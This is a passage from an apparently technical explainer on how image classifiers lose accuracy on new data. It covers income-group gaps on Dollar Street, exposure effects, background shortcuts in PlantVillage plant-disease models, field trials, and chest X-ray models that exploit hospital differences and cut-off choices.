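*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) set out the protocol behind the most recent results. It assigns each household to an income group by dividing the logarithm of its income by three and rounding to a whole number. With natural logarithms, this puts the borders at about $90 and $1,800 a month. The score is a hit rate, the share of images for which the model's predictions include a correct label. *DINOv3* reports these hit rates for three models:

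| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 76.3% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 81.6% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

Even DINOv3 has a lower hit rate for the low-income group than for the high-income one, though the gap has narrowed from 26.9 points with SEERv2 to 21.3. Because the high-income group has little room left to improve, it helps to compare the misses as well. SEERv2 missed 40.3% of low-income images and 13.4% of high-income ones, a ratio of 3.0. DINOv3 missed 30.4% and 9.1%, a ratio of 3.3, so by this measure poorer households have fallen slightly further behind.

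*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict a model's accuracy on new kinds of images, also finds little sign that the difference is closing. On a sample of 1,600 Dollar Street images, the models it rated best gained more points on higher-income households than on lower-income ones. The sample covers incomes from $210 to $1,841, so it excludes the poorest group in the table.

Photographs from poorer homes may be harder for models because the objects look different, the rooms are darker, or the setting differs, as when a toothbrush is outdoors rather than in a bathroom. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared each of about 14,000 images with three typical images of the same class and recorded how it differed. The differences in accuracy were most closely associated with texture, partly hidden objects,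 and dark lighting. Low image resolution is an unlikely cause, since *Bridging the Digital Divide* found that resolution varies little between locations.

Dark or partly hidden objects are harder for any model, while unfamiliar textures suggest transfer loss. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to train a model on many photographs from low-income homes, and 289 households are far too few. GeoDE, a 2023 collection, allows a comparison between regions instead. People in six regions of the world photographed 40 kinds of object on request, so differences between the regions don't depend on what people like to post online.

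### How an average hides a group

A single accuracy figure would not have shown most of this. Suppose a test set has 10,000 household photographs, 500 from low-income homes, 2,500 from medium-income homes and 7,000 from high-income homes. Model A has DINOv3's hit rates. Model B is invented, and scores 1.5 points higher than model A on the high-income group and 20 points lower on the low-income group. The overall score is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its hit rate, which for model A is 0.05 × 69.6 + 0.25 × 85.7 + 0.70 × 90.9 = 88.5.

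| Model | Low income (5% of images) | Medium income (25%) | High income (70%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 88.5% |
| B | 49.6% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 88.6% |

Model B has the higher overall score by a tenth of a point, although it fails on half of the photographs from low-income homes. Those photographs make up a twentieth of the test set, so a 20-point loss on them lowers the overall score by only one point, and a small gain in the largest group makes up for it.

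Now suppose a company uses one of these models in a region where 60% of the photographs come from low-income homes, 30% from medium-income homes and 10% from high-income homes. Model A would score 76.6% and model B 64.7%. Both scores are well below the published figure, even though the hit rate within each group is the same as in the test. A gap can arise purely because the groups make up different shares of the test set and of the photographs the model is used on. If evaluators publish the hit rate for each group, users can work out the overall score for their own mixture.

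Scores for small groups are less certain, and the number of images can overstate their certainty. With 500 independent images and a hit rate of 69.6%, the standard deviation of the score is 2.1 points. But Dollar Street has about 56 images per household, and those from one home share lighting, furniture and probably a camera. If hits on two images from the same home have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance is 1 + 55 × 0.05 = 3.75 times as large, and the standard deviation is about 4 points. Adding homes would reduce the standard deviation much faster than taking more photographs in the same ones.

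### Changing only the light and the camera settings

Photographs from different homes differ in their objects, rooms, light and cameras all at once. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, kept the objects and the room fixed and changed only the light and camera settings. They placed two to five objects of one kind, such as water bottles or computer mice, on a grey cloth in a blacked-out room. They photographed each of 100 such scenes under two levels of light, using many combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensor sensitivity. They discarded pictures that were almost entirely black or white, which left 37,558.

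Only two of the 23 classifiers tested on SNAP scored about as well on its pictures as on ImageNet. The others lost between 10 and 50 points, although the scenes are simple and the objects belong to ImageNet classes. For the better classifiers, most of the loss came from extreme exposures. Eight of the ten best matched or exceeded their ImageNet scores on photographs within two stops of the best exposure (one stop doubles or halves the light). The average loss on SNAP therefore depends heavily on how many very dark and very bright pictures it includes. Such pictures are rarer in ordinary collections, where cameras chose the settings automatically for 50 to 80% of the images.

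Some errors were unrelated to exposure, such as most models' failure to recognise mobile phones. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute this failure to the old phones in ImageNet's photographs. Only zero-shot models that had not been trained on ImageNet's labels recognised modern phones. Training on those labels may make a model worse at recognising objects that look different from ImageNet's, as it may have done for Perception Encoder on ObjectNet.

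Classifiers also sometimes gave different answers for nearly identical pictures. For example, a slow shutter with a small aperture can give almost the same picture as a fast shutter with a large one. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped such pictures of each scene and counted the groups in which the standard deviation of a model's accuracy was larger than its mean. Even for the five best classifiers, nearly 10% of groups met this criterion. When answers are scored as simply right or wrong, the standard deviation exceeds the mean only if the model is right on some of the pictures but fewer than half. The count therefore misses groups where a model is right on, say, 60% of the pictures, so the true rate of inconsistency is higher.

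The pair also compared people with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Both had to identify the kind of object in a picture and count how many there were. The 43 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and answered 66% of the questions correctly on average, while the best model scored 77%. People's average was low because they could only guess on the nearly black pictures. On well-exposed pictures, people scored 89% and the three best models scored 77 to 80%. People also did better than almost all the models on the very bright pictures.

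## Plant disease: from leaves in a laboratory to leaves in a field

ObjectNet randomises the room around each object. PlantVillage, the most studied collection of plant disease photographs, instead shows single leaves on plain backgrounds. These backgrounds still predict the disease, although they should give a model hardly anything to learn from, and models trained on PlantVillage do badly on photographs from elsewhere.

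### From 99% to 31%

PlantVillage has about 54,300 photographs of leaves from 14 crops, in 38 classes such as "tomato, late blight" and "tomato, healthy". *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) reports that the photographers worked outdoors, in sun or under cloud, although papers often call their pictures laboratory images. The photographers picked each leaf, placed it against a grey or black background and photographed it with the same camera.

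Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained two kinds of network on PlantVillage. The best, a GoogLeNet pretrained on ImageNet, labelled 99.35% of the held-out images correctly. PlantVillage often has several images of the same leaf, as the waste collections do of the same bottle. The team knew which leaf appeared in 41,112 of the images, and kept all of those from one leaf together in either the training set or the test set. Leakage from repeated leaves can therefore explain little of the score.

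For an external test, the team searched Bing and the website IPM Images for photographs of the same diseases and checked the results by eye. This produced two small sets, of 121 and 119 images. Accuracy was 31.4% on the first and 31.7% on the second, compared with 2.6% for guessing among 38 classes. With 121 images, the 95% interval for the first accuracy is about 24% to 40%, so the gap of 68 points is uncertain by several points in either direction.

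Some of the difficulty would not arise in practice, because growers know which crop they are growing. When the team told the model which crop each image showed, accuracy on the first set rose to 48%, compared with about 23% for guessing among that crop's classes.

### A classifier that sees eight background pixels

Mohanty and colleagues worried that their networks might be learning the lighting or the camera set-up, so they also trained them on images of leaves with the background removed. GoogLeNet's accuracy on held-out images fell by only a tenth of a percentage point. A network can therefore classify the leaves almost as well without the background, but it may still use the background when there is one.

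Noyan tried the opposite, removing the leaf and keeping only eight pixels from each image, one in each corner and one halfway along each side. Noyan then trained a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, to name the class from those pixels alone. It was right on 49.0% of the held-out images. As a control, Noyan ran the same test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds. The forest scored 11.7% there, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

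Noyan attributes the link between grey backgrounds and disease labels to the kind of capture bias that Torralba and Efros described. If the photographers worked through one class at a time, each class would have its own light and its own shade of grey. Mohanty and colleagues noticed very strong colour casts in parts of the collection. A network can learn to associate a bluish grey with one disease, a shortcut like using grass and sand to tell cows from camels.

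The 49% accuracy probably overstates capture bias somewhat. Noyan split the images at random without grouping them by leaf, so the random forest may have classified some test images correctly because it was trained on another photo of the same leaf. Splitting by leaf and by photography session would show how much this matters. The 2.6% figure for guessing assumes classes of equal size. PlantVillage's classes are unequal, but none contains close to half of the images, so always guessing the largest class would still score well below 49%.

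Cutting out the leaf does not solve the problem, because the same light falls on the leaf. To show this, Noyan measured the blur of each image and gave the random forest only that number. It scored 11.7% with the blur of the whole image and 10.0% with the blur of the cut-out leaf. This is weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result, because unequal class sizes could explain part of such low scores, and the blur measure may also reflect real differences in texture between species.

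### Running background-only and leaf-only tests

The eight-pixel test shows that a collection's backgrounds contain information about the labels. Whether a particular trained model uses that information takes a second test. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, scored one network on three versions of the same test images. The two tests combine into a procedure that needs no new photographs:

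1. **Split the images by leaf**, and also by day or session if anyone recorded it.
2. **Train a simple classifier on pixels from the edge of the image**, after checking that no leaf reaches them. Compare its accuracy with the share of the largest class, which is what a program would score by always giving the same answer.
3. **Mark the leaf in each test image.** Molhi and colleagues did this with colour thresholds. These are easy to reproduce but can miss brown or yellow tissue, so look at the results for diseased leaves. A lesion that the mask misses ends up in the "background".
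4. **Make a leaf-only and a background-only version of each image.** For the background-only version, cover the leaf with a rectangle, because a leaf-shaped hole can reveal the crop.
5. **Score the trained model on all three versions.** A background-only score well above the share of the largest class means that the model can get labels from the background. A large drop on the leaf-only version suggests that it depends on the background, although an unfamiliar black surround can also confuse a model.
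6. **Swap the backgrounds.** Paste each leaf onto a background from its own class and then onto one from another class. Both versions have the same pasting marks, so a difference in accuracy comes from the background itself.

Molhi and colleagues used 15 PlantVillage classes of tomato, potato and pepper. Their network scored 98.97% on the original images, 96.62% on the leaves alone and 23.58% on the backgrounds alone. They compare the background score with 6.7%, the chance level for 15 equal classes. But the largest class has 3,209 of the 20,638 images, so always guessing that class would score about 15.5%, only about 8 points below the background score. Some of those points may come from leaf outlines that remained after masking, as the team points out.

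The team had trained this network on equal parts of original images, cut-out leaves and leaves on random backgrounds to discourage it from using backgrounds, so its low score doesn't show that ordinary PlantVillage models ignore the background. They give no background-only score from before this training, so the training's effect is unknown. They also did not test the network on field photographs.

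The team also summarizes the results in a coefficient, (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.76, and interprets it as the share of the model's performance that comes from the leaf. That interpretation doesn't follow, because a model that didn't use the background at all, and always predicted the largest class for images without a leaf, would get 0.84 instead of 1. The three accuracies are easier to interpret than the coefficient.

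### Networks that look away from the leaf

Most recent studies measure the gap on PlantDoc, a collection by Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019). The team downloaded about 20,900 pictures from Google Images and the search engine Ecosia, searching for the names of PlantVillage's 38 classes. Four people filtered the pictures using published descriptions of each disease, and two people checked every image. After dropping classes with fewer than 50 images, the team had 2,598 images in 27 classes. Many show several leaves, cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. But these are pictures that people chose to put online, so they only roughly represent what a farmer would photograph.

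In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) designed a network with about 193,000 parameters, small enough for cheap phones. They trained it and two larger networks on PlantVillage, then tested all three on 252 PlantDoc images. The larger networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, while the small one was trained from scratch.

| Model | PlantVillage | PlantDoc, 38 possible answers | PlantDoc, 27 possible answers |
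|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, pretrained | 99.77% | 28.57% | 31.35% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 99.67% | 26.98% | 30.16% |
| TinyCNN, from scratch | 98.88% | 13.10% | 17.06% |

TinyCNN and MobileNetV2 score less than a point apart on PlantVillage but 15 points apart on PlantDoc. Waste classifiers with and without pretraining showed the same pattern, but the two plant models differ in size and design as well as pretraining.

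To find out why accuracy fell so sharply, Ho-Lam and Nguyen used Grad-CAM, a method that shades the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. In the PlantDoc examples they show, including healthy leaves that the network classified correctly, more than 80% of the shading lies outside the leaf. They conclude that the networks had partly learned to recognise the conditions in which the photographs were taken instead of the symptoms.

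### Do attention maps prove the cause?

Maps like these fit the shortcut explanation but are weak evidence for it. Ho-Lam and Nguyen show only a few cases and call their measure a qualitative diagnostic, since it depends on how a program outlines the leaf. Earlier maps suggested the opposite. One from Mohanty and colleagues shows a network responding to the diseased spots on an apple leaf in an image from the web, and others from Singh and colleagues highlight lesions. The apple map is also weak evidence, because it shows the network's first layer, which mostly detects edges and colours and would respond to the spots even if the final answer didn't depend on them.

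The direction of causation is also unclear. A network has to give an answer even when it detects no familiar features on a leaf, so its attention may shift away from the leaf because recognition has failed. A better test would be to change the background and check whether the answer changes.

Singh and colleagues came close to testing the effect of the background when they cropped PlantDoc's photographs to the individual leaves. A VGG16 network trained on PlantVillage scored 15.1% on the whole images and 19.7% on the crops. The small gain suggests that clutter around the leaf isn't the main problem, but the crops are small and blurry and still contain some background. Cropping also can't remove a shortcut based on the colour of the light, since that affects the leaf too.

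Errors and ambiguities in PlantDoc's labels must explain some of the fall. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked expertise in plant disease and that some labels may be wrong. Their example is two tomato diseases, bacterial spot and Septoria leaf spot, that are hard to tell apart by eye. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) had to remove duplicate PlantDoc images that appeared under different classes. Some photographs show healthy and diseased leaves together, as *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) notes, so a single label can't describe them. Others show fruit or other parts of the plant, according to *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026), whereas PlantVillage has only leaves.

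Nobody has counted the wrong labels in PlantDoc, but they can't be the main cause of the drop. About 70% of the labels would have to be wrong for label errors alone to bring a nearly perfect model down to 29%. Networks that also train on PlantDoc reach 60 to 71% on its cropped leaves, which would be hard to explain if most labels were wrong.

Two collections can also use the same disease names for different tasks. Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, found that accuracy fell sharply when models trained on one collection of grape leaves were tested on another, and most sharply for object detectors. In some of these collections the boxes mark single patches of disease, and in others they mark whole leaves. A detector trained on one kind of box will score badly on the other even if it recognises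 the disease.

### Potato leaves: convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP

How far the score falls also depends on the model. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on 945 photographs of potato leaves with early blight, late blight or no disease. The photographs came from a phone app for farmers, from Africa, from Peru and from the internet. Seven models had been trained on PlantVillage's 2,152 potato images. Of these seven models, three were convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and four were transformers, which cut the image into patches and can relate distant patches.

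The remaining two were versions of CLIP, which matches images to text. The team tested them zero-shot, with no training on PlantVillage. They gave CLIP several descriptions of each class, such as a leaf with concentric brown spots and yellow halos for early blight, instead of just the class name.

| Model | Type | Macro-F1 on field photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 30.2 |
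| InceptionV3 | Convolutional | 32.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 33.7 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 35.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 47.1 |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 52.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 61.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot | 56.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot | 66.3 |

With this mix of classes, random guessing would score a macro-F1 of about 32, so the convolutional networks were hardly better than guessing. ResNet50's AUC was also close to chance, between 0.48 and 0.56 over five training runs.

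Benabbas and colleagues attribute the transformers' higher scores to their ability to use the whole image. The results only partly support this, since the transformer Swin-T scored just 1.5 points higher than the best convolutional network. ViT-B/16 is also several times larger than any of the convolutional networks, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of design.

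CLIP's result is more informative about shortcuts, because CLIP wasn't trained on PlantVillage and so couldn't have learned its backgrounds there. The best zero-shot model beat every model trained on PlantVillage, just as Perception Encoder did better on ObjectNet without ImageNet's labels. But the lead is narrow and depends on the measure. ViT-B/16 had a higher AUC than the zero-shot model (0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80), so it ranked the photographs better, though on balance it classified fewer of them correctly. CLIP may also have been trained on some of the 281 test photographs from the internet.

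In one of its errors, CLIP classified a leaf with early blight as healthy. The symptoms were not clearly visible in the photograph, which would limit any model.

### A phone app in a cassava field

The training photographs for a trial in Tanzania also came from fields, so plain backgrounds can't explain its results. In *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019) trained an object detector on 2,415 photographs of cassava leaves from experimental fields. They chose the clearest, most severe symptoms, hoping the model would recognise milder ones too.

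For the field test, an expert picked 120 leaves with about 720 leaflets. A third of the leaves had mosaic disease, a third had brown streak disease and a third had green mite damage. Half of each group had pronounced symptoms and half had mild ones. The team wiped the leaves clean, shaded them on sunny days and photographed them with a phone, whereas the training photographs came from a 20-megapixel camera. They also filmed the app's screen as it analysed the leaves live.

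| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs, pronounced symptoms | 94.0% | 67.6% | 0.79 |
| Field photographs, pronounced symptoms | 91.9% | 39.3% | 0.54 |
| Field video, pronounced symptoms | 89.6% | 39.8% | 0.48 |
| Field photographs, mild symptoms | 75.0% | 16.8% | 0.26 |
| Field video, mild symptoms | 81.2% | 15.8% | 0.25 |

On field photographs of pronounced symptoms, F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.54, a relative drop of 32%. Precision barely changed, so when the app named a disease it was still usually right, but it missed many more diseased leaflets. The app displayed a diagnosis only if the model's confidence was at least 85%. A lower cut-off might catch some of the missed cases but would also produce more false alarms. Ramcharan and colleagues recommend tuning for recall.

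The fall from 0.54 to 0.26 is the clearest evidence that the stage of a disease affects the model's performance. The phone and the app were the same, and only the severity of the symptoms differed by design. Recall fell most for mosaic disease, from 33.6% to 4.4%. Mosaic disease distorts the leaf's shape only when it is severe, so the model had probably learned to rely on the distortion. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 20 leaves, and leaflets on the same leaf resemble each other.

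A follow-up, *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020), found the same effect of severity. The app, now called Nuru, identified mosaic disease on 83% of leaves from plants with intermediate symptoms and 37% of leaves from plants with mild ones. Checking more leaves per plant helped a lot. With six, the app correctly diagnosed 93% of plants with mosaic disease, 73% with brown streak disease and 93% with mite damage.

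The app also improved between versions. On 170 photographs that experts had labelled, the 2018 version scored between 30% and 54% depending on the phone, and the 2020 version scored between 62% and 68%. On the only phone model that the team used both times, accuracy doubled from 34% to 68%. Trained agricultural advisers averaged 49% on these photographs and trained farmers 23%, so an app can lose much of its accuracy in the field and still be more accurate than the people it is meant to help.

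Mrisho and colleagues also checked the experts' labels by testing 75 plants for viruses. The experts' visual diagnosis matched the laboratory result for 95% of plants on mosaic disease and 81% on brown streak disease. Most of the brown streak disagreements were infected plants that the experts had judged free of symptoms, and a model is unlikely to detect those infections from a photograph either.

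### What training on field photographs recovers

Singh and colleagues measured how much training on PlantDoc's own images helps. All the networks in the next table were pretrained on ImageNet. The team tested the networks that were then trained only on PlantVillage against all of PlantDoc, and the others against the fifth of PlantDoc held out from training.

| Network and test images | Trained on PlantVillage | Trained on PlantDoc | Trained on PlantVillage, then PlantDoc |
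|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, whole images | 15.1% | 13.7% | 29.7% |
| VGG16, cropped leaves | 19.7% | 44.5% | 60.4% |
| InceptionV3, cropped leaves | 30.8% | 46.7% | 62.1% |
| InceptionResNetV2, cropped leaves | 39.9% | 49.0% | 70.5% |

Adding PlantDoc images to the training data raised accuracy on cropped leaves by 31 to 41 points. If these networks score about 99% on PlantVillage, as most do, the increase closes roughly half the gap between each network's scores on the two datasets, so at least that much of the gap was transfer loss. This estimate would be too high if the crops were split at random, because leaves from one photograph could then appear in both the training and test sets.

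The rest of the gap may partly reflect the small dataset and low image resolution, not just the difficulty of field images. PlantDoc averages fewer than 100 photographs per class, too few to show how well a network could do with plenty of field images. The team also shrank every image to 100 pixels wide, which hides small lesions in a photograph of a whole plant and may explain the very low scores on whole images.

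PlantVillage is still useful for training. Networks that trained on it before PlantDoc scored 15 to 22 points higher on the crops than networks that skipped it. They must have learned something about leaves that carries over, not only about backgrounds.

Field photographs can also introduce a new shortcut if they cover only some of the classes. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 18 had only field photographs, 28 had only laboratory ones and 12 had both. A model trained on it can rule out many diseases just by recognising that a photograph was taken in a field. To prevent this, each class needs photographs from every setting, ideally in similar proportions.

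## Chest X-rays and eye photographs from other hospitals

When one hospital has far more sick patients than another, a collection that combines their images can contain the same kind of shortcut as a plant collection with field photographs of only some diseases. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much this shortcut can add to a held-out score. They also tested the same models on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images.

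### Pneumonia models in three hospital systems

The team used 158,323 chest X-rays from three U.S. sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Average age | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
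| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) |

Pneumonia is much more common in the Mount Sinai images partly because of who had X-rays there. Most of the images come from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images are of outpatients. The labelling methods also differ. People labelled the Indiana images from radiologists' reports, and programs did this for the other two sources. The Mount Sinai program counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. In a check described in the study's preprint, *Confounding variables may degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), this program found 34 of 41 positive reports and wrongly flagged 7 of 81 negative reports.

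Zech and colleagues took a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet and trained separate versions on NIH images, Mount Sinai images and both together. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai images by patient and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each model's AUC, with scores on held-out images from its own training source in bold.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
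|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | **0.802** | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | **0.931** |

Three of the five comparisons between a model's own source and a new one show a statistically significant drop. The Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH images, the NIH model from 0.750 to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, and the pooled model from 0.931 to 0.815 on Indiana images. The two single-hospital models also scored lower on Indiana images than on their own hospitals' images, but not significantly. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop. The 95% interval for the Mount Sinai model in Indiana runs from 0.674 to 0.838, which is consistent with a loss of more than 0.12 or a small gain.

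The Mount Sinai model scores 0.085 lower on NIH images than on its own. Even the model trained on NIH images reaches only 0.750 on them, so 0.052 of that drop comes from the images being harder and 0.033 is transfer loss. The NIH model drops by only 0.055 on Mount Sinai images because they are easier, but its transfer loss is 0.107. Some of that loss may reflect shortcuts within the Mount Sinai images that only a model trained there could learn.

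### An AUC of 0.86 from the name of the hospital

The pooled model had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.733 on the NIH part and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part. A model can score higher on a mixture than on either part because AUC compares every positive image with every negative one, and most of those pairs here come from different hospitals.

A rule could rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and otherwise ignore the image. Together the two sources have 15,868 positive images, 91.5% of them from Mount Sinai, and 138,648 negative images, 79.9% of them from NIH. In a random pair of one positive and one negative image, the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of the time, and the rule ranks all of these pairs correctly. When both images come from the same hospital, its ranking is random and correct half the time.

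| Positive image from | Negative image from | Share of pairs | Hospital-only rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Always |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Half the time |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Half the time |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Never |

The rule's AUC is 0.731 + 0.5 × (0.184 + 0.068) = 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images, where the proportions differ slightly.

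The same table can account for the pooled model's score. If a model also ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, and matched the pooled model's AUC within each hospital, its overall AUC would be 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929, almost exactly the 0.931 that the team measured. The pooled model was no better than the single-hospital models at finding pneumonia among a hospital's own patients, so its high score on the mixture comes from telling the two groups of patients apart.

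Some of that separation can occur without the model learning which hospital has more pneumonia. The Mount Sinai model never trained on an NIH image, yet its AUC was 0.862 on the mixture, higher than on either hospital's images alone. It presumably gave higher scores to Mount Sinai images in general, whether because the patients looked sicker or because of how staff took the X-rays. Mixing hospitals in a test set can therefore inflate AUC, and calculating a separate AUC for each hospital avoids the problem.

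### Hospitals that a network can recognise

To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, and it named the right source for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. Covering the markers would not have hidden the source, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions alone, on average. The researchers suspect that it detected subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

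Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so even a model for a single hospital can score higher by recognising the machine.

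To test whether networks use such differences, the team built five training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all patients in each set had pneumonia.

| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals mixed | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
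| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the mixed test set. Making prevalence unequal raised the mixed score by up to 0.16 but did not raise the Indiana score. The Indiana score fell as the imbalance grew, but this is less certain because there were only 39 cases, and the 95% intervals for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819) and the most unbalanced one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

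Pooling hospitals isn't necessarily harmful. In the main experiment, the pooled model had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, though the intervals overlap. Its training set was also the largest.

An external test can only detect shortcuts that fail at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that detects the tube would do well at any hospital where most of the patients with this diagnosis have already been treated, but would miss new patients in an emergency department.

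### Predictive value and cut-offs

A doctor who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the patient is ill. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the medical name for precision. It depends on sensitivity, the medical name for recall, and on specificity, the share of healthy patients that the model doesn't flag:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

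The next table shows a hypothetical model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% everywhere, used on 10,000 patients at three levels of prevalence. The first level is Mount Sinai's and the last is NIH's.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.2% | 3,078 | 658 | 342 | 82% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.2% | 108 | 988 | 12 | 10% |

The model is equally good at all three hospitals, but at the last one nine out of ten alarms are false. The pooled pneumonia model shows the same effect. When Zech and colleagues set its cut-off to catch 95% of cases at each hospital, its PPV was 49.1% at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at NIH. Its specificity was also lower at NIH, but even with Mount Sinai's specificity, its PPV at NIH would have been only about 2%.

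A hospital that installs a model usually can't set the cut-off this way, because it would need labelled images of its own. It uses the developer's cut-off instead, which can fail even if the model ranks patients as well as before. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick patients. The AUC is 0.92, and a cut-off of 1 gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84%. If a new machine adds 1 to every score, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. But at the old cut-off, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 50%, so the model flags half of the healthy patients.

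A model that distinguishes small melanomas from harmless moles at the back of the eye may have had a milder version of this problem. According to *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), its AUC was 0.88 on both the held-out and the external images, but on the external images its sensitivity fell from 100% to 80% and its specificity rose from 74% to 81%. The external set had only 53 images, so some of this change may be due to chance.

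### A children's benchmark with an unusual test split

Cut-offs can also fail on a benchmark's own test images. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, a September 2026 audit, found this in a benchmark of chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. The benchmark's published split has 5,216 training, 16 validation and 624 test images, and many researchers treat the test images as a random sample of the same collection.

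The auditors' classifier distinguished training images from test images with an AUC of 0.697, which rose to 0.898 when it saw only X-rays of healthy children. As a control, the auditors split the training images in two by patient, and the classifier distinguished the two parts with an AUC of only 0.542. The published data include too little about how staff took and selected the images to explain the difference.

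The auditors then trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis using only properties of the image files, such as width, height, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 99.2% in cross-validation on the training images, but 49.6%, which is chance level, on the official test images. The makers must have stored or processed the two classes differently in the training images, and the difference doesn't carry over to the test images.

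Pooling all the images and splitting them again at random therefore puts this shortcut in both the training and test sets. The audit cites two studies that did this and reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%. One of the audit's best networks scored 85.8% on the official test images. These figures come from different models, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the shortcut. The audit also didn't show that any network uses the shortcut. A network doesn't receive the file size, but an image's original dimensions can leave traces after resizing, as they did in the large web collections.

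For the main test, the auditors trained nine networks and chose each cut-off on validation images taken from the training pool. The network with the highest AUC, 0.974, flagged 99.6% of the children with pneumonia but also 37% of the healthy ones. Balanced accuracy averaged 78.7% across the networks. Choosing the cut-offs using the test labels, which would be cheating, would have raised it to 87.0%, so much of the shortfall came from the cut-offs rather than from poor ranking.

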